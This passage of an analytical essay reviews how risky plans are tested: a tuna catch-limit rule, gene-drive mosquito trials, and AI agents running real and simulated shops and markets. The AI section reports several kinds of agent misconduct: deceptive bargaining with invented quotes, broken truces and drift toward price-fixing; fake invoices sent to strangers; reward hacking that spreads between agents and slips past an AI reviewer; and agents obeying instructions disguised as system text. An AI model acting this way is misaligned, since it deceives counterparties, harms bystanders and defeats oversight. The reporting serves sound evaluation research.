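CCSBT publishes the full Cape Town formula, which in outline is:

next limit = current limit × (1 + catch-rate term + close-kin term) × young-fish multiplier

The multiplier is 1, meaning no change, if recent gene-tagging estimates average between 1 million and 2.6 million fish. If the average is lower, the multiplier is the average divided by 1 million, raised to the power 1.5. If the average is higher, the multiplier is the average divided by 2.6 million, raised to the power 0.25. An average of 0.8 million would cut the limit by 28%, whereas an average of 3.25 million would raise it by only 6%. The rule is designed to respond more strongly to low estimates than to high ones. However, the cap of 3,000 tonnes also applies to cuts. From the 2026 limit of 20,647 tonnes, a 28% cut would be about 5,900 tonnes, so the rule could make only about half of that cut at once.

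CCSBT assesses the stock every three years but does not use the assessment to calculate the catch limit. Scientists can therefore keep arguing about the size of the stock without delaying the decision on catches.

The results so far are good. In its 2026 assessment, CCSBT estimates that the stock is at 28% of its original level, with a range of 21% to 37%, and expects it to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early. Comparing the 28% with the 2011 estimate of 3–7% would exaggerate the recovery, because CCSBT now uses a measure that gives more weight to older fish. CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) gives the low point on the new measure as 10%, in 2009, so the stock has nearly tripled since then.

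A 70% probability of reaching a target means that 70% of the simulated runs reached it, so the figure depends on which models the scientists included and how much weight they gave each one. It doesn't measure how badly the other 30% went.

### The undeclared catches

CCSBT had adopted an earlier procedure in 2005 but never used it, because fleets turned out to have been catching far more tuna than they declared. *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008), a paper from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes how the underreporting was discovered.

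There had been warnings for years. In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 tuna boats, 40 of them identified as Japanese, in an area that Japan had officially closed. In the late 1990s people noticed that Japanese markets seemed to be selling more southern bluefin than CCSBT's members were allowed to catch. Scientists submitted an analysis but withdrew it over doubts about the market figures. In 2005 the Australian government analysed the auction records again, using documents from its own fishing industry, and Australia and Japan agreed to an independent review.

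Auction records are hard to convert into catches, because some tuna bypasses the auctions, some is sold at more than one, and some stays frozen for years. The reviewers could not agree on a single estimate, so their 2006 report gave two. Both implied very large undeclared catches, of about 178,000 tonnes between 1985 and 2005.

The panel could not say where the fish had come from. An Australian minister, quoted by World Fishing, blamed the whole amount on Japan. Japan did not accept the findings, but it reported in CCSBT's *Review of Japanese SBT Fisheries in the 2006 Fishing Season* that its boats had caught 1,790 tonnes more than their 2005 quota of 6,065 tonnes. It also accepted a new quota of 3,000 tonnes. CCSBT's scientists have since worked on the assumption that Japanese boats took a substantial share of the undeclared fish.

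This undermined the tests of the first procedure. *The management procedure* (Basson, Polacheck and Davies, 2007) explains that the tests assumed past catches had been reported without error or bias. The scientists had known they should test what would happen if this assumption was wrong, but could not agree how. The New Zealand report says that "even the most fundamental data" were now unknown, and CCSBT could not carry out a formal stock assessment in 2006.

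The models included plenty of uncertainty about the fish but assumed that catches were reported accurately. In a control structure, a declared catch is feedback from a fleet to CCSBT, and an STPA analyst would have to ask why that feedback might be false. One obvious reason is that a captain who caught too many fish had an incentive not to report them all. As with Bear Stearns and its lenders, CCSBT relied on the same people to carry out its decisions and to report back. The review's figures show little or no undeclared catch before 1989, when the quota first became tight enough to restrict Japanese boats, though the problem began earlier if more tuna bypassed the auctions than the panel assumed.

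More observers on the boats might not have revealed the unreported catch. Polacheck and Davies found that observers recorded catch rates similar to those in the logbooks, or slightly lower. They suggest that boats may have fished outside the official season, or recorded southern bluefin as another species, such as bigeye tuna. The evidence of unreported catch came from auction halls in Japan, and no model of the fish would have included those auctions.

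CCSBT has partly corrected for the undeclared catch. Its scientists assume that 25% of the undeclared fish came from fishing trips that were otherwise reported, and they adjust the old catch rates accordingly, which raises the figure for 1994 by 44%. But they had considered anything from 25% to 75% realistic, so the correction is partly a guess. They also tested whether the Cape Town Procedure could cope with some unreported catch. The genetic data are probably a better safeguard, because neither genetic method depends on a captain's count of the catch.

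### When the rule no longer applies

A rule can be trusted only in conditions like those in which scientists tested it. CCSBT therefore agreed on what to do in "exceptional circumstances", when following the rule might be highly risky or inappropriate. Every year its scientific committee checks:

- other indicators of the state of the stock and the fishery
- whether anything has affected the data that go into the rule
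- whether the fish population is changing in ways that the test models did not allow for
- whether the fishery has changed substantially
- whether catches have exceeded the limit

The committee compares each new catch rate and gene-tagging estimate with the range that contained 95% of the simulated values when the scientists tested the rule. A figure outside that range counts as exceptional. Missing data or an important discovery about the fish can also count as exceptional.

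The committee then judges how serious the problem is and advises CCSBT's member governments, which decide what to do. If the limit might be too high, the governments should treat the rule's figure as a maximum, and an urgent new assessment guides how far below it they set the limit. CCSBT warns against using the provision for "tinkering" with limits that somebody dislikes.

In 2012, for example, the aerial survey found so few young fish that the result was at the edge of the tested range. The committee looked at other evidence and noted that the Bali Procedure had worked in tests with low numbers of young fish. It kept the catch limit unchanged and asked for more analysis.

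The most recent cases are harder to judge. In 2025 the committee declared an exceptional circumstance because CCSBT had cut the budget for gene-tagging, which changed the data going into the rule. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, recommended developing and testing a new rule if the changes continued. They also worried about the longline catch rate, which was higher than in any year since 1969 and at the edge of the range in which the rule had been tested. Japanese boats now fish in fewer places, so a statistical model has to estimate what they would have caught elsewhere. In recent years the model has produced high estimates for areas where nobody fished.

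That catch rate was the main reason the rule called for 3,000 more tonnes a year from 2027, the largest increase it allows. The committee recommended the increase anyway. In 2026 it declared the latest catch rate exceptional too, but kept its advice because the trend was positive and the risk to the stock therefore seemed low. CCSBT set the limit at 23,647 tonnes.

This reasoning is a little circular. If the high catch rates partly come from estimates for places where nobody fished, they are weak evidence that fish are plentiful. The committee also had close-kin results within the expected range and rising recent gene-tagging estimates, so the increase may well be safe. But the committee didn't use the provision to change a limit in any of these cases. The cases show that it notices when the rule is outside its tested range, but not that governments would accept a lower catch as a result.

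### What a market would lack

It is hard to tell how much of the recovery is due to the rule. The stock was at its lowest in 2009, three years before the Bali Procedure set its first limit, and Japan's quota had been halved by then. If undeclared fishing also fell after 2006, the stock might have grown under any moderate limit. There is no second stock of southern bluefin, managed in the old way, to compare it with.

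The procedures clearly helped governments agree. After years of deadlock, CCSBT has used them to set limits for six periods in a row. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) describes the Bali Procedure as the first comprehensively tested rule adopted for an international tuna stock, and as an alternative to closing the fishery. However, agreement has been fairly easy to keep because the limit has more than doubled since 2012, and governments have not yet had to accept a deep cut set by a formula.

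The fishery also has four advantages that an AI plan for a market might lack. The first is that the managers control one number, the total catch. A reviewer could give the plan to lower the price of grain the same advantage by insisting that it vary only how much grain the government bought each month. A plan that also negotiated contracts and changed import rules would be much harder to test because there would be so many possible combinations.

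A few governments can enforce the tuna limit, although they took more than 15 years to discover how poorly they were enforcing it. The government that buys grain controls only its own purchases and can't stop another country from banning exports or a trader from hoarding.

Data on tuna arrive once a year. A gene-tagging estimate takes about two years to produce, and CCSBT usually calculates a limit more than a year before it takes effect. This schedule is still fast enough for a fish that can live 40 years. A grain market produces data much faster, but its prices can jump within days.

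The tuna scientists had an advantage that is entirely absent in a market, because fish do not learn the rule and change their behaviour in response. Grain traders would, so Lucas's objection to relying on past behaviour applies. If the government promised to sell imported grain whenever the domestic price went above $300 a tonne, traders would no longer store grain in the hope of selling it for $400 after a bad harvest. In a bad year the government would then have to supply much more grain than it would expect from past shortages. Scientists could also test the rule on models in which traders respond like this, but only for responses they had thought of. The tuna scientists did not include a fleet that under-reported its catch when the quota became tight, although that is a simpler response than many that traders could make.

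## Releasing modified mosquitoes against malaria

A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population by itself. Nobody could recall one after release, whereas CCSBT can lower a catch limit that proves too high, because most boats will stay in port when governments tell them to. Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium funded by the Gates Foundation, hopes to use a gene drive against the mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa. It has worked towards this in stages, beginning with modified mosquitoes that soon die out. At each stage, risk assessors had to judge the dangers without a full model of the ecosystem.

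### Faster than ordinary inheritance

A mosquito has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes one at random to each offspring. A new gene that neither helps nor harms the mosquito therefore tends to stay about as rare as it began. Connolly, Mumford and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation*, describe how a gene drive becomes more common. The drive makes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome, which lacks the drive. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the chromosome that has the drive, so both chromosomes then carry it. This happens in the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, so well over half the offspring inherit the drive.

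Suppose a gene drive makes up 1% of all copies of a gene, mosquitoes mate at random and the drive never fails to copy itself. If the drive's share in one generation is *q*, its share in the next is *q* × (2 − *q*).

| Generation | Share of an ordinary gene | Share of a gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 1% | 27.5% |
| 7 | 1% | 72.4% |
| 9 | 1% | 99.4% |

A gene drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. If carriers leave 20% fewer offspring, a rare ordinary gene becomes 20% less common each generation, but a rare drive becomes 60% more common because it is inherited twice as often (2 × 0.8 = 1.6).

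The drive that Connolly and colleagues assessed depends on this. It disrupts a gene that female mosquitoes need. Females with one copy of the drive can usually breed and bite, but females with two copies are sterile and cannot bite. While the drive is rare, nearly all its carriers have only one copy and pass it on. Once it is common, many females inherit two copies, so the population falls.

*Gene drives in our future* points out that drives of this kind persist and spread to every population that interbreeds with the first. Connolly and colleagues simulated releasing 5,000 males a year for six years in only 1% of the settlements in a region covering parts of eight West African countries. In some places the mosquitoes almost disappeared, while in others the drive and the wild gene reached a balance. The researchers expected the drive to cross into closely related species, so they counted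 all nine species in the group as targets. Scientists have proposed ways to reverse a drive, but *Identifying and detecting potentially adverse ecological outcomes* (Hayes, Hosack and colleagues, 2018) notes that nobody has tested them in the field.

### Forty-six pathways to harm

Connolly and colleagues, some of whom worked for Target Malaria, listed 46 pathways, each split into steps, by which releasing this drive could damage biodiversity, water quality, human health or animal health. They did not try to predict how every species would respond.

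In one pathway, a predator eats both the malaria mosquito and another insect that carries disease. If the malaria mosquitoes vanish, the predators starve and the other insect multiplies. The researchers turned each step into a testable claim. The first is that no predator lives mainly on the malaria mosquito, which biologists can check by looking for mosquito DNA in predators' guts. If that claim is true, they don't need to ask whether the same predator also eats another disease carrier.

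This works without a full ecosystem model because a pathway can't be more likely than its least likely step. If one step has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the pathway's probability is at most that, however little anyone knows about the other steps. Hayes and colleagues similarly suggest that measuring one essential step may be enough for a decision.

For 35 of the pathways, a more effective drive would reduce people's and animals' exposure to the harm, because there would be fewer mosquitoes. For eight, it could increase exposure. Another disease carrier might take over the malaria mosquito's habitat, for example, or people might lose their immunity and then face a return of malaria. Both have happened after ordinary malaria control. In East Africa in the 1950s, insecticide greatly reduced one malaria mosquito, and the numbers of its competitors rose sharply. In Senegal, malaria declined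 after a campaign with bed nets and new drugs, but returned about 30 months after people received the nets, partly because they had lost immunity. Connolly and colleagues argue that these are risks of any successful malaria control. That is true, but if a competing mosquito multiplied, a health ministry could not stop a drive the way it can stop spraying.

The method also cannot assess a pathway that nobody has listed. Hayes and colleagues warn that analysts may miss some pathways because they must describe an ecosystem as an engineer would describe a factory, which is very difficult. They cite large British field trials of weedkiller-tolerant crops, in which the crops affected wildlife because farmers changed how they farmed. Almost nobody had listed this hazard beforehand.

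The mosquito list doesn't seem to depend too much on who drew it up. According to *Problem formulation for gene drive mosquitoes designed to reduce malaria transmission*, four workshops in Africa produced pathways very similar to those from an earlier workshop in the United States. But the workshops all used the same method, so they may have missed the same things. Connolly and colleagues deliberately left out social, economic and legal questions, including what happens when a drive crosses a border, and suggested that other kinds of assessment could deal with them.

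### From sterile males to male bias

Target Malaria has worked in Burkina Faso since 2012 and brought its first modified eggs into the country in November 2016. It planned to learn from two simpler strains before releasing a gene drive.

| Strain | What happens to the added gene | Release in Burkina Faso |
|---|---|---|
| Sterile male | It dies with the released males, unless females escape with them or the sterility fails | Bana, July 2019; the plan allowed for 2,000 to 10,000 modified males |
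| Male bias | Half of the offspring inherit it, and it fades over several generations | Souroukoudingan, 11 August 2025; about 16,000 modified males |
| Gene drive | Most of the offspring inherit it, and it spreads | None |

In Target Malaria's *Independent ecological risk assessment for a small-scale field release* (2018), Keith Hayes and colleagues at CSIRO assessed the first release. They based the assessment on concerns local people had raised, such as whether the mosquitoes would spread more disease. Six outside experts estimated the relevant probabilities, and the team updated the estimates with laboratory and field data where it could.

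The team assumed a release of 5,000 males, with up to 25 females included by accident. It predicted that the males would be gone in about 10 days and the females and their female offspring in about 65, with a range of 6 to 152 days for the females. It estimated the probability that the gene would spread in the local species within a year at about 1 in 1,100. It also estimated a 29% chance that the modification would make a female better at transmitting malaria than a wild one, but the risk fell to 3% once the team allowed for how few modified females there would be.

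According to the assessment, its predictions might be wrong if traps still caught modified mosquitoes three months after the release. Catching none soon after the release would be weak evidence that none remained, because traps catch only a few per cent of the mosquitoes present. After three days of searching without finding any, there would still be a 30% chance that some modified males were there.

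The 2019 trial showed that the modified, sterile males survived less well and moved less than their unmodified brothers. The trial was useful because a laboratory can't show how far a mosquito will fly in a village. But these males carried a different modification from the planned drive, so a drive strain might not have the same weaknesses.

The male-bias strain came closer to a gene drive because its males are fertile. About 95% of their offspring in the laboratory are male, but only half inherit the added gene, according to Target Malaria's *Non gene drive genetically modified male bias mosquitoes* (2023). *Problem formulation for a small-scale field study* (Hayes and Hosack, 2025) lists seven potential harms from this strain and 19 pathways to them, and acknowledges that some of the pathways are speculative. It proposes 22 desk studies, six laboratory tests and five field observations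 to check the pathways, so two-thirds of the checks need no new experiment.

CSIRO's models predicted that the gene would disappear within two years, according to Target Malaria's (2023) summary of the assessment. They also predicted a small, temporary fall in the target species and even smaller rises in two related species that carry malaria too. These changes would be no larger than normal seasonal swings, and Target Malaria considers the risk negligible. A large and lasting fall could have different effects, and Toé, Kientega and Lingani (2026), in *Ecological analysis of mosquito larval communities in Burkina Faso*, were still studying which other species a gene drive in that country might affect.

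### Six weeks from permit to termination

The male-bias release had all the permissions it needed. According to Target Malaria, Burkina Faso's biosafety agency authorised it on 11 July 2025 and the environmental assessment agency approved it four days later. An ethics committee and the local communities also agreed. *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) reports that the team released the mosquitoes on 11 August.

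On 18 August the authorities told the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the project. The biosafety agency had issued its permit under that ministry's supervision six weeks earlier. Officials sealed the buildings that held the modified mosquitoes and said they would destroy the remaining samples, according to APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*.

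No published account attributes the halt to an ecological finding. Kupferschmidt describes a disinformation campaign that led to a government raid on the project's laboratories, and reports that the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) calls Target Malaria the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the country's military rulers. The halt makes CSIRO's predictions harder to check, though it doesn't refute them, because the gene was supposed to vanish within two years and the team that released it had to stop work after one week.

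CSIRO's 2018 report explicitly excluded the social risks named in Burkina Faso's laws. This was reasonable for a study of whether mosquitoes would do harm, since cancelling a trial doesn't harm an ecosystem. But a reviewer also needs to know whether a plan will run as intended, so the diagram should include the government. An STPA analyst would then have asked what might make the government withdraw its permission. The analyst might not have foreseen a disinformation campaign, but could have asked who would monitor the released mosquitoes if the team had to leave.

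The order could work only because the strain was designed to fade. A working gene drive would have kept spreading despite an equally prompt order from the ministry, perhaps into countries that had never approved it.

No published report up to December 2026 describes a release of gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. *Malaria control*, a November explainer from the news site SciDev.Net, describes gene-drive research as "nearing Africa". Work on other modified mosquitoes continues in Africa, including a study in Djibouti that the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced in *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*.

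### What a small trial cannot show

Researchers can learn from an early stage about whatever it shares with the final one. Sterile males can show how well modified mosquitoes survive and how far they travel. Male-bias mosquitoes can show how long a gene lasts in a wild population and whether it passes into related species. *Predicting the spread and persistence of genetically modified dominant sterile male mosquitoes* (Ickowicz, Foster and colleagues, 2021) argues that such strains let researchers compare their predictions with what happens before they move on to a gene drive.

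But CSIRO expected the 2019 release not to harm other species because it would be too small and short to affect them noticeably. For the same reason, the trial could not test the eight pathways that become more dangerous as a drive succeeds. Researchers can learn what happens when malaria mosquitoes almost vanish from a region only by nearly eliminating them there.

Rare events are also hard to rule out. If an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its probability is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 5,000 mosquitoes, that limit is 0.06%. If a gene drive later reached 100 million mosquitoes, an event with a probability just below that limit could still happen almost 60,000 times. Hayes and colleagues recommend calculations of this type, but point out that it is unclear whether one trial is a mosquito, a mating or a fertilised egg.

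A larger trial would need to compare treated villages with untreated ones, because mosquito numbers vary so much. *Requirements for designing cluster randomised control trials* (2025) uses five years of counts from four villages in Burkina Faso to work out how big that comparison must be. But a gene drive might spread to the untreated villages, making the comparison unreliable.

The grain plan has a similar weakness. A government could buy a thousand tonnes of grain to see how the market responds, but foreign exporters would have little reason to react until it bought a million.

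### The case for going ahead

*Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines* records that some scientists, campaigners and politicians have called for a moratorium on gene-drive research or for strict precaution. The best reply is that a drive can be designed to limit its spread. A "daisy-chain" drive has separate parts, each of which helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first part, so it gradually disappears, and the others stop spreading one after another. Other designs spread only once they are already common in a population, so a few stray mosquitoes should not establish them elsewhere.

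If the final product is itself self-limiting, most of the objection to staging disappears. A trial in one district could use the same strain as the full programme, which would then proceed district by district and could stop if something went wrong. But a self-limiting strain would need many more releases, and money is short. The world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024 against a target of $9.3 billion, according to mosquito biologist Fredros Okumu's article in Think Global Health, *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*.

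Researchers could also test an unlimited drive on a remote island, where they would see it spread and suppress a real population. This would be far more informative than releasing sterile males, but isolation can fail. A rabbit virus escaped from field trials on Wardang Island, off South Australia, and *Advancements and Future Prospects of CRISPR-Cas-Based Population Replacement Strategies* warns that a few escaped insects could be enough to establish a drive. The results also might not apply to the mainland, because the outcome in the West African simulations depended on the seasons and on how well villages were connected.

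Delay can also do harm, because malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, most of them African children. Okumu argues that African countries should test gene drives themselves instead of rejecting them because of speculative rumours.

But malaria cases can fall without a gene drive. Burkina Faso recorded 7.3 million cases in 2025, down from 10.8 million the year before, according to TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025*, and no gene drive contributed to that fall. Other countries have done worse with the existing tools. Between 2023 and 2024, cases rose by 2.9 million in Ethiopia and 1.9 million in Madagascar. Deaths from malaria are a strong reason to test self-limiting drives soon, but a weaker reason to release an unlimited one while nobody has shown in the field that it could be reversed.

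## A shop and a marketplace run by AI agents

The mosquito trials were too small to show what a gene drive would do to a whole region. A simulation can cover a region without putting anyone at risk, so a reviewer might hope to skip the control structure, run an AI plan in a simulated world and watch what happens. Shopkeeping is a good test of that hope, because AI models have run shops both in simulation and in the real world.

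### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, released a simulated vending business in February 2025 (Backlund and Petersson, 2025, *Vending-Bench*). An AI agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders stock by email, sets prices, and sends a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash.

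The simulation calculates total daily sales for each product and doesn't model individual customers. The AI model GPT-4o supplies each product's reference price, usual daily sales and elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. The program calculates each day's sales from these, then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drink has a reference price of $2, usual sales of 8 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.50, which is 25% more, sales fall by 1.5 × 25%, or 37.5%, to 5 a day. The wholesalers are slightly more realistic, because the program looks up what a real wholesaler sells and GPT-4o writes the reply.

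The best model in early 2025 finished with an average of $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But even the best models failed in some runs. Typically the agent assumed an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, failed to stock the machine, and then got sidetracked. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI. In STPA's terms, the agent had a wrong process model, and the simulation exposed the error without anyone having to anticipate it.

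### A real shop with real colleagues

Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. It was a small fridge with baskets and an iPad for payment, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month. Anthropic's first report, *Project Vend*, says the shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts and free items, and it sold them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When an employee questioned giving a staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claude announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

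The agent controlled the simulated customers by setting a price, but real customers could also control the agent by messaging it and getting the price changed. A control structure for the real shop therefore needs an arrow from the customers to the agent, labelled "ask for a discount", which the sales formula cannot represent. An analyst could have drawn that arrow quickly, without running anything.

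The real shop was also partly simulated. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and the email tool could not send real emails, so the first phase tested Claude with real customers but not real suppliers.

By the time Anthropic published its second report, *Project Vend* (2025), in December, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared and the business had spread to New York and London. The shopkeeper now ran on newer Claude models, could see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also gave it an AI chief executive to impose discipline. This agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A diagram that showed the chief executive as a separate check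 on the shopkeeper would therefore be misleading.

Staff kept finding new weaknesses. One employee offered a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another persuaded the shopkeeper that an employee had been elected chief executive. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

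### The latest results

GPT-6 Astra ranks first in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a newer version of the simulation that covers a simulated year. Andon Labs has meanwhile moved on to bigger real businesses. It gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). In the company's newest test, three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the result for each business.

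| Test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | One simulated year | GPT-6 Astra ended with $15,515 on average, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 |
| Project Vend, second phase | Real office shops in three cities, 2025 | Few loss-making weeks by December |
| Luna's shop | Real shop, 2026 | Sales but no profit by August |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | 15 real online businesses, 77 hours from 30 November 2026 | 12 sales in all, and every business lost money |

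The table can't show that simulations overstate how well AI agents run businesses, because the models and the businesses differ, and few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in the newest test with an average loss of $89, largely by doing very little. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing. A fair comparison would run the same model in the same type of business for the same length of time, both in simulation and in the real world.

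Some of the real results also make the agents look better than they were, because people stepped in. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. In Project Vend, the organisers had to take the business back from the supposed new chief executive.

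The real tests also affected people who had nothing to do with the business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents, each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. After email providers blocked one agent's mass mailings, it sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. An agent could send the same invoices in Vending-Bench, but no strangers would receive them, and the score counts only the agent's own wealth. The designer of a simulation has to decide what to include and what counts as a loss, as an analyst does before drawing a control structure.

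### What later versions added

The second version of the simulation added hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says that this version builds on lessons from real deployments. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven real machines in offices and more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). This is a sensible way to improve a simulation, but it requires a real shop where mistakes do little harm, and there is no equivalent for a grain market.

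Andon Labs also built an Arena in which several agents compete. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a vending machine for a simulated year and could email one another under false names. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports. It recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later moved towards a similar arrangement.

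The simulation exposed a serious hazard without any real customer overpaying, which is what a reviewer would want. It exposed the hazard only because Andon Labs had included competitors in the simulation. Most of the newer retail simulations listed in *AutoVend* (2026) contain a single business.

### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger market that researchers led by Microsoft built in late 2025. Every customer had an AI assistant, and every business had an AI sales agent. The assistants could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. All the customers and businesses were invented, and they traded either Mexican food or building work.

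Each customer wanted certain items and certain features, such as parking. The researchers scored a purchase like this:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business supplies everything the customer asked for and 0 if it doesn't. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $12 on average, a customer who gets it for $10 at a suitable restaurant gains 24 − 10 = $14. At a restaurant without the parking they asked for, the same customer loses $10.

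When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, some models brought customers' total gain close to the maximum. They did worse when they had to search, and worse still when the search returned more results. Going from 3 results to 100 cut the total gain by 4% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 (with its reasoning set to a minimum) and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

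The assistants also tended to take the first offer they received. They chose it 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10- to 30-fold.

Some businesses tried to manipulate the assistants with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or text disguised as a system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and disguised instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. These models are more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

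A test of one agent choosing between three offers would also have shown the preference for the first offer. It would probably have missed the harm from longer lists, which seems to depend on how assistants and businesses interact. Bansal and colleagues suspect that assistants given longer lists start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, receive poor offers early, and accept one of them.

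They also warn that businesses would compete to reply quickly instead of improving their food or lowering their prices. That is plausible, but the simulation didn't show it. The agents in this market didn't learn from earlier trades, so no restaurant could discover that replying quickly was profitable. A reviewer who cares about how a market adapts to a plan would need a simulation with that kind of learning, which the researchers left for later.

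### Cheating that spreads between agents

Adding other agents can change an agent's behavior even when its instructions and model stay the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would be checked by several automatic tests, one of which was faulty and rejected correct code. Agents could honestly accept the failure or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

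When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. When that record included cheating by a teammate that had been marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A reviewer who had tested agents only on their own would have seen the 7% rate and might well have approved the team.

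Vaid tried the obvious safeguard, an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents who saw the cheat still copied it, though nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. Rejecting the cheat is still dangerous because the rejected code stays on the record, where other agents can see how to pass. A control structure would make the rejection look like a safe action.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% cheated after three rounds.

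These results depend heavily on details. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. Vaid concludes from this that cheating emerged spontaneously, but a follow-up traced it to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that read that sentence cheated just as readily. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A reviewer can't assume the 94% applies to another team, but can insist that somebody test the actual team with its own record and instructions.

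Such a test is fairly realistic for a plan carried out by AI agents, because the simulation can use the same agents that will do the work. It still needs stand-ins for people such as farmers, lenders and shoppers.

### How well language models stand in for people

The simplest stand-in is a language model told to answer as a certain kind of person. Its accuracy depends on what it has to predict. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. That is impressive, but a survey records what people say after reading a text, not what they do with their money.

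Individuals are much harder to simulate. Peng and colleagues (*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, 2025) gave language models detailed information about real Americans and compared each model's answers with that person's in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and the models' answers varied less than the people's. Hu and colleagues (*SimBench*, 2025) tested whether models could reproduce the spread of answers in a group. The best model scored 41 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming every answer is equally common and 100 is perfect. Training models to follow instructions improved results on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them on questions where people don't. Newer models may do better, but the lack of variety in their answers matters a great deal for markets.

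An invented example, adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on riots, shows why. Five traders are deciding whether to hoard grain, and each will start once a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first trader hoards unprompted, which sets off the second, and soon all five are hoarding. Suppose a simulation gets the average threshold right, at 2, but gives every trader that same threshold. No trader starts hoarding, so the plan looks safe in the simulation.

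### What a clean run is worth

A clean run should reassure a reviewer more if the simulation catches a larger share of harmful plans. Suppose one plan in five does serious harm and the simulation never raises a false alarm.

| Harmful plans that the simulation catches | Chance that a plan is harmful after a clean run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 95% | 1% |

If the simulation is poor, the clean run barely lowers the estimated risk from its initial 20%. Running the plan a thousand more times doesn't help if the simulation makes hoarding impossible.

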